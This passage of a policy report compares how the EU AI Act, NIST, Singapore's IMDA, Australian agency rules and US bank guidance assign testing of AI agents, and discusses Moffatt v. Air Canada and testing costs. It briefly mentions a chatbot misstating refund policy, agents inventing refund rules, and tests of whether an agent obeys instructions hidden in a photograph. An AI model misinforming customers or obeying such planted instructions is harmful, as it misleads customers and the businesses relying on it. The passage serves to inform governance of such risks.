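The Act instead places testing mainly on the provider. As Mukundan and colleagues note, Articles 9 and 10 cover risk management, testing and data quality. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance to suit the system's purpose, but the Act lets them choose the figures. A company that builds a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, so these duties apply to such in-house agents too.

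Despite this division, deployers will still have to show how they use, monitor and log each system. An adviser writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, often meets deployers who overlook this and believe that evidence is "the vendor's job".

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties for uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

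Most high-risk systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors often replace the model underlying an agent, so an agent's exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change. The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and these could make the deployer's duties more specific.

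### Official guidance on testing agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a method for organisations that want to design their own tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft in August and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages, which the retailer might apply like this:

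1. Articulate and organise: state what the retailer needs to know, such as whether the agent can settle ordinary refunds alone.
2. Define and construct: choose the measures and build the tests, such as a set of held-out requests and some attempts to get round the payment cap.
3. Apply and measure: run the tests and record the results.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: work out which conclusions the results support and which they leave open, then use them in the decision.

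The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, welcomes this because he has seen organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. But a manager who wants to launch an agent could choose an easy objective in the first stage and follow the other three stages faithfully. The method is therefore much less effective at restraining a deployer that has already decided to launch than at helping one that wants to learn about its agent.

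Singapore's advice is more specific about agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It advises them to test before deployment whether an agent does its tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly, then to release it gradually and keep monitoring it. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary of the first version by the law firm CMS, describes the framework as a best-practice guide.

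The May 2026 version, revised after feedback from more than 60 companies, also recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If the retailer's employees approved 300 refunds in a row, spending two seconds on each, the retailer could tell from these figures that the review had probably become a formality.

The Australian Government's criteria are requirements only for government agencies. An agency must measure how often each agent completes its tasks, check that it stays within its constraints and access rights, and repeat the validation periodically. It must also check whether the agent chooses the right tool, passes it accurate values and retrieves information correctly from memory. One suggested method is to compare the agent's results with a prepared set of inputs and correct outputs.

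These criteria include no minimum success rate or minimum number of test cases. An agency whose agent failed four of ten test cases would have no official figure to judge that result by.

| Text | Who tests | What | When | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law, high-risk systems) | Provider, while the deployer monitors | Performance for the intended purpose | Provider before sale or first use, deployer during use | Provider chooses it in advance |
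| NIST draft (guidance) | The organisation assessing the system | Whatever its objectives require | As needed | No common pass mark |
| IMDA framework (guidance) | Organisation deploying the agent | Task accuracy, policy and tool use | Before and after release | No figure in the executive summary |
| Australian Government criteria (mandatory for agencies) | Agency | Success rate, constraints, tools, environment and memory | Continuously, with periodic re-validation | None |

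### Banks and the models they buy

US banks were validating models bought from vendors, such as those that estimate which borrowers will default, long before they could buy AI agents. In 2011, regulators issued guidance, often cited as SR 11-7, on the risk of basing decisions on faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

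Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The principles still apply when a vendor keeps the code, data or method secret, because the bank can compare the model's output with what happened.

Suppose a bank runs a vendor's model on old loans to 10,000 borrowers, and the model predicts that 3% of them, or 300 people, will default. If 420 actually defaulted, the model is too optimistic for this bank, however well it did elsewhere. The retailer can test an agent on past refund requests in much the same way, without seeing the vendor's code.

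The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made.

However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide on controls for these systems through their general risk management, and for now they have less detailed official advice on testing an agent than on validating a credit-scoring formula. The guidance is also unenforceable and mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announces a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

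### What Moffatt v. Air Canada decided

Without a rule on testing, a deployer may find out only after an accident whether a court thinks it was careful enough. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a false statement by the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

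A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

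The tribunal didn't decide how much testing reasonable care requires. Air Canada had given it no information about how the chatbot worked, so it had no test results to weigh. The decision leaves open whether the airline would have won by showing that the chatbot answered 99% of fare questions correctly. It also doesn't bind other courts, and because the case concerned wrong information from a chatbot, it didn't address agents that take wrong actions.

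The retailer should still expect to be held responsible for its agent's false promises. Records of its tests and checks would help it argue that it had taken care, but they would help the customer if they showed that the retailer knew the agent often invented refund rules and released it unchanged.

### Who should test what

The developer knows the model best and can test it once for thousands of customers. The vendor controls the scaffold and can see how the agent fails at other companies. The deployer knows its own policy and customers, and may have to pay for mistakes, as Air Canada did. Each therefore has a good reason to do some of the testing, but could also find an excuse to leave it to the others.

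The EU's rules make the provider responsible for most of the testing of high-risk systems, while the US banking guidance calls for banks to validate even the models they buy. IMDA advises organisations to define responsibilities clearly with their vendors. Tabassi and colleagues treat how to divide responsibility and legal liability among developers, deployers, platforms and users as an open research question.

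Mukundan and colleagues would put the burden of gathering evidence on the institution that relies on an AI system's output in decisions that affect people's rights or opportunities. They give the example of a program that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs. Good results on photographs justify using it to detect the disease, but a clinic that wants it to guide referrals or treatment also needs evidence from that setting, and can't leave gathering it entirely to the developer.

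The argument is convincing about what somebody has to test, but a small deployer may be unable to pay for it. If each test case costs $20 to prepare and $1 to run and grade, as in the earlier example, a test of 1,000 cases costs $21,000. The retailer would give its agent about 102,000 requests a year, so the test would add about 21 cents to the cost of each. A shop with a hundredth of that traffic would need just as many cases to support the same claim, so its test would cost more than $20 a request, about as much as an average error. The shop would also need nearly a year to collect 1,000 real requests.

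A small shop, unlike the retailer, could have an employee check every proposed refund. With only about 85 such requests a month, this would take about seven hours, while the retailer would need about 700. Checking everything uses up much of the labour the agent was meant to save, and reviewers miss errors, but it may suit a shop better than a test it can't afford.

The vendor could also make testing easier for all its customers by supplying a copy of the order system, a stand-in for the payment service and a program for grading runs. Each shop would then need to provide only its policy, its requests and the correct results. The shop should grade some runs by hand, because otherwise the vendor would be grading its own product. The shop should also keep some cases from the vendor until the final test.

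### Shared and third-party testing

Small deployers can also pool their tests. If 20 shops using the same agent each contributed 50 requests, they would have 1,000 cases for about $1,050 per shop. This works well for questions they share, such as whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a photograph.

A pooled result can be badly wrong for one member, though. Suppose the agent fails on 4% of requests at 19 of the shops and on 42% at the twentieth, which has unusual rules for returns. The pooled failure rate would be 5.9%, and the twentieth shop might release the agent with confidence. Its own results would reveal the problem, because about 21 of its 50 cases would fail. The other shops would learn less from theirs, since even 50 cases without a failure support only a claim of about 94% success.

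An independent tester can offer expertise that a small shop lacks, and has less reason than the vendor to want a good result. It can also keep the test cases secret so that developers can't train on them. NIST is launching a programme that tests AI models on hidden data in a closed environment, but the first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a retailer would learn very little from the results about how well an agent handles refunds.

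The EU AI Act already provides for independent bodies to check whether some high-risk systems meet its requirements before they are sold. The European Parliament and Council included "Agentic AI" in a new list of technologies that these bodies can apply to cover. Their approval would be useful to a buyer, but the buyer would still have to find out whether the agent applies the buyer's own policy correctly.

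Independent testing also needs funding. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain independent evaluators, and note that the cost of evaluation limits who can do it. If vendors pay, they have a reason to choose the most lenient tester. If deployers pay, the smallest ones may go without testing unless a trade association or shared fund covers the fee. The funding also has to cover retesting, because an agent may be running on a different model within months of being approved.
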